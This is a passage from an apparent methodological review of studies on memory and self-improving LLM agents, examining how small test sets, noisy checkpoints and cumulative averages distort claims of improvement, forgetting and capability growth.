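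Most methods had higher online accuracy than the agent without memory, but they rarely improved steadily. Held-out scores rose and fell, and agents often scored higher with an intermediate memory than with the final one. Dong and colleagues suggest that later updates overwrite or dilute useful memories.

Some of these patterns are hard to interpret because the held-out sets are small. The HumanEval set had 32 tasks, according to the study's appendix, so one task changes a score by 3.1 points. With the smaller model, the final scores were 68.8%, 71.9%, 75.0% or 78.1%. The agent without memory solved 24 tasks, the best methods solved 25 and the worst solved 22. At a true rate of 75%, the standard error of one score is 7.7 points.

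The next table gives the same calculation for all six sets. The minimum detectable change is based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between two scores on the same tasks. The last column covers final held-out scores with the smaller model.

| Task set | Held-out tasks | Standard error of a score | Minimum detectable change | Largest difference from no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 32 | 7.7 points | 21 points | 6 points |
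| MATH500 (mathematics) | 280 | 2.8 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| APIBench (calling software libraries) | 120 | 4.3 points | 12 points | 14 points |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 96 | 5.1 points | 14 points | 8 points |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 129 | 4.1 points | 11 points | 3 points |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 24 | 8.8 points | 25 points | 17 points |

Only the APIBench difference is larger than the smallest difference the design could reliably detect. It is about 3 standard errors, short of the 3.25 that a Bonferroni correction for all 44 comparisons would require. Dong and colleagues also point out that most methods finished below the agent without memory on APIBench. Seven of the eight did, but three of those were only 0.3 points below, which is less than half a task.

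The reported trends are slopes fitted to the held-out scores. The study details only one run checkpoint by checkpoint, and that run had nine, evenly spaced from task 97 to task 873. If the other runs also had nine, the HumanEval slope has a standard error of about 6 points over the whole run. In that case, all eight HumanEval trends are within the noise, including the steepest, a fall of 10.7 points.

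Across all six sets, six of the 44 slopes differ from zero by more than 1.96 standard errors. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of these changes are probably real. The two steepest falls relative to their standard errors are both on APIBench, for a method that remembers only the last three or ten tasks. Its memory can't accumulate, so these slopes may reflect which tasks were most recent at each checkpoint.

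Noise also makes it likely that an intermediate memory will score higher than the final one. If an agent never changes, each of its nine scores has an equal chance of being the highest, so the best score comes before the last checkpoint eight times in nine. On HumanEval, with the same correlation of 0.5, the best of nine scores would exceed the last by about 8 points on average. Even if an agent really gained 10 points over the nine Engineering checkpoints, the chance that every score was higher than the one before would be well under 1%.

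A simple control would be to test the agent without memory nine times on the same held-out tasks. Any changes in its scores would be noise, which the researchers could compare with the changes in the other curves.

The forgetting measure is biased upward because it subtracts the latest result from the best one so far. Suppose an agent always solves or always fails 80% of the tasks and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Even if the agent never changes, its measured forgetting will be 0 at the first retest, 5 points at the second and 9 points at the fifth. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally increased with the length of the period, but this bias alone would produce that pattern. Backward transfer is less prone to the bias because it compares two single results, so lucky and unlucky attempts tend to cancel.

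The contents of one agent's memory are better evidence of real damage. The agent kept at most 20 rules while working through the engineering questions, which were grouped by subject. Five of its rules were about heat and steam at task 97, but none were from task 582 onwards, after the questions had moved on to electrical engineering. Dong and colleagues tracked a held-out question about steam condensing in a pipe, which the agent answered correctly at four of the first five checkpoints and at none of the last four.

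If four correct answers fell at random among nine checkpoints, all four would be in the first five about 4% of the time. That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because the researchers chose the question to illustrate the problem. The loss of the rules, however, is a direct observation that doesn't depend on a noisy score. The study used only one order of subjects for each task set, and in another order the agent would have lost different rules at different times. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this but say that repeating everything in several orders would cost too much.

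### Early peaks in a running average

Online accuracy in SeqMem-Eval is the share of all tasks so far that the agent has solved. Dong and colleagues measure how far this running average falls from its peak to its final value. On HumanEval with the smaller model, it fell by 9 to 17 points for all eight methods, a pattern they describe as early high performance followed by degradation.

A running average of a few tasks varies much more than an average of many. If an agent's true success rate is always 84%, the standard error is about 10 points after 13 tasks and 3 points after 132. High values are therefore most likely near the start, and the average then settles towards the true rate. For an agent that never changes, the expected drop from peak to end is roughly

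0.8σ√(1/n₀ − 1/T)

where σ is the standard deviation of one trial, T is the number of tasks and n₀ is the first task at which the researchers look for a peak. The published minimums never come before a tenth of the way through, which suggests that the researchers left out the first tenth. With n₀ = 13, T = 132 and a success rate of 84%, the formula gives about 8 points, and larger drops are not rare. Three of the eight methods peaked at 100%, which means only that they had solved every task up to then.

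All eight methods also faced the tasks in the same order, so harder tasks in the second half would lower every curve. The table of these drops leaves out the agent without memory, whose drop would have shown how much of the decline came from the tasks.

The largest drop, on ALFWorld, is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. The running average of a method that stores workflows fell from 100% to 51%. The other three methods tested there fell by 12 to 25 points on the same tasks, so this method may well have damaged its own memory. But the agent without memory also finished at 53%, and easier tasks at the start could explain part of the fall.

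### Late growth in MemGuard's cumulative averages

A cumulative average can also hide improvement. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that scores the quality of every stored record and later uses the score to decide which records to retrieve, merge or archive. For its main experiments, the paper plots the cumulative average at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each task stream.

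Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its first 800 tasks and 60% of its last 200:

| Share of the stream completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate within the latest fifth | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Cumulative average | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |

The agent's success rate has tripled, but the average has risen by only 8 points. If these were trials of a hazardous capability with a threshold of 50%, the average would still be well below the threshold after the agent had crossed it.

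A reader can recover the results for each part from the running averages. If C₅ is the average after all five parts and C₄ the average after four, the success rate in the last part is 5C₅ − 4C₄. Here that is 5 × 28 − 4 × 20, or 60%. If the averages are read off a chart to the nearest point, the answer could be off by up to 4.5 points, so it is better for researchers to publish the results for each part.

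Wang and colleagues did so for one longer experiment. They ran their system and ReasoningBank on 2,294 software issues in the order people reported them. The table shows how many percentage points higher their system's resolution rate was than ReasoningBank's.

| Share of the stream completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in the cumulative average | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
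| Lead within the latest fifth | 0.00 | 0.66 | 4.04 | 4.25 | 5.88 |

By the end, the current lead was twice the cumulative lead. Both systems received the same issues in the same order, so a change in difficulty would not by itself create a lead. But the experiment did not include an agent without memory, and the lead would widen whether the new system improved or ReasoningBank got worse.

The experiment also followed only two lineages of each system. Each fifth contains about 459 issues, so trial noise gives the lead a standard error of at most about 2.3 points. Zeng and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 3.9 points between ReasoningBank lineages. If both systems varied that much here, the combined standard error would be about 4.5 points, and the final lead of 5.88 points would not be significant. The main experiments used five lineages in each setting, and the lead over ReasoningBank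 was significant in all 16 settings after correction for multiple tests. However, those tests compared average success over the whole stream, so they can't show whether the lead was growing.

The meaning of a flat cumulative curve depends on whether it shows a running total or a running average. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cumulative gains of two existing memory systems for teams of agents often grew slowly or levelled off on coding tasks, and concludes that the systems reuse too little of their experience. A running total of extra successes levels off when the memory has stopped helping, but a running average also levels off when the memory is helping as much on recent tasks as on earlier ones.

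### A collapse between two good scores

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests frozen snapshots of agents instead of using running averages. The agents rewrite parts of their own harness and go through the same 80 training tasks five times. The study tests a snapshot on 35 validation tasks after each pass, and compares the starting agent with a later one on 55 held-out tasks.

In one run, which updated the harness after every 10 training tasks, the agent completed 39 of 40 updates while its held-out success rate fell from 38.2% to 23.6%, a loss of eight tasks. Counting completed updates is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent. The runs that updated after every 20 and 40 tasks gained 9.1 and 1.8 percentage points, and the one that updated after all 80 lost 16.4.

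The four runs also give a rough estimate of the noise. They differed only in how many tasks the agent studied before each update, so their starting scores of 38.2%, 40.0%, 41.8% and 41.8% are in effect four test results for the same snapshot. Their standard deviation is 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 6.4. A fall of 14.5 points is far outside the noise if the true standard deviation is 1.7 points, but would not be statistically significant if it is 6.4. Zheng and colleagues also found faults in the rewritten software in both of the runs whose scores fell, which makes real damage the more likely explanation.

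The cause of the damage is less certain. The study suggests that updating after 10 tasks gives the agent too little evidence and too many chances to break something, while 80 tasks are too many to analyse at once. But each setting had only one lineage. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, lineages with identical settings changed by −15 to +33 points, so four runs can't show which update size is best.

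For the run that updated after every 20 tasks, Zheng and colleagues retested the 80 training tasks after each pass. The starting agent solved 34, the agent after the fourth pass solved 6, and the final agent solved 43. A change to the harness had broken how it assembled messages, and the last pass fixed the problem. Testing only at the start and end would have missed the drop.

Such a collapse could mislead a developer who treats a low score as evidence of safety. At a success rate near 7%, the software-maintenance agent could work for hundreds of tasks before its next test under the distance-based rule. But the agent in this study gained 46 points in one pass through 80 tasks, because it had never lost its abilities. A developer who sees a sudden fall should check whether the software still works, and plan the next test from the earlier, higher score until they know the reason.

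The overall rise from 34 solved tasks to 43 is less clear than the collapse. The final agent solved 13 tasks that the starting agent had failed, and failed 4 that the starting agent had solved. If the agent had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Both scores also come from the tasks that the agent learned from. On the held-out tasks, it went from 22 successes to 27.

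In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) compared five systems that rewrite skills from records of past work, and found that gains on training tasks can be misleading. One system gained 14.9 points on its training tasks but lost 2.7 on held-out ones. Another gained only 3.7 points in training but 18.0 on held-out tasks. In a separate experiment, they tested a set of skills before and after one round of refinement, which raised scores by 3.7 to 6.7 points for models of different sizes. Two tests are enough to measure such a gain, but not to show whether a second round would add as much.

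### How the researchers chose their intervals

| Study | When the tests happened | Test tasks | Lineages | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Every 97 tasks in the engineering example | 24 to 280, held out | One task order per task set | Fewer checkpoints save compute |
| Wang and colleagues | Every fifth of the stream | The agent's own work | Five, or two in the long experiment | None given |
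| Zheng and colleagues | After each pass through 80 training tasks, with held-out tests of the starting agent and a later snapshot | 35 for validation, 55 held out | One per setting | The end of a pass is a natural break |
| Belikova and colleagues | Before and after one refinement round | From a benchmark of 382 | One refined set of skills | The study concerns a single round |

None of these studies bases its interval on how fast the agent was expected to change, the kind of justification Collins and Graham asked for. Dong and colleagues suggest choosing checkpoints adaptively in future work, and Zheng and colleagues suggest choosing snapshots to fit a budget.

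For a developer who wants to copy one of these designs, the number of test tasks matters more than the interval between checkpoints. Suppose the developer of the software-maintenance agent tests it at the nine checkpoints from the engineering example, with 2 points of checkpoint noise. With 96 trials at each checkpoint, a fitted line could detect growth as small as about 19 points per 1,000 tasks. With 32 trials, as on HumanEval, the minimum detectable growth would be about 31 points per 1,000 tasks. The developer using 32 trials would therefore have less than an 80% chance of detecting the agent's whole 30-point rise to the threshold.
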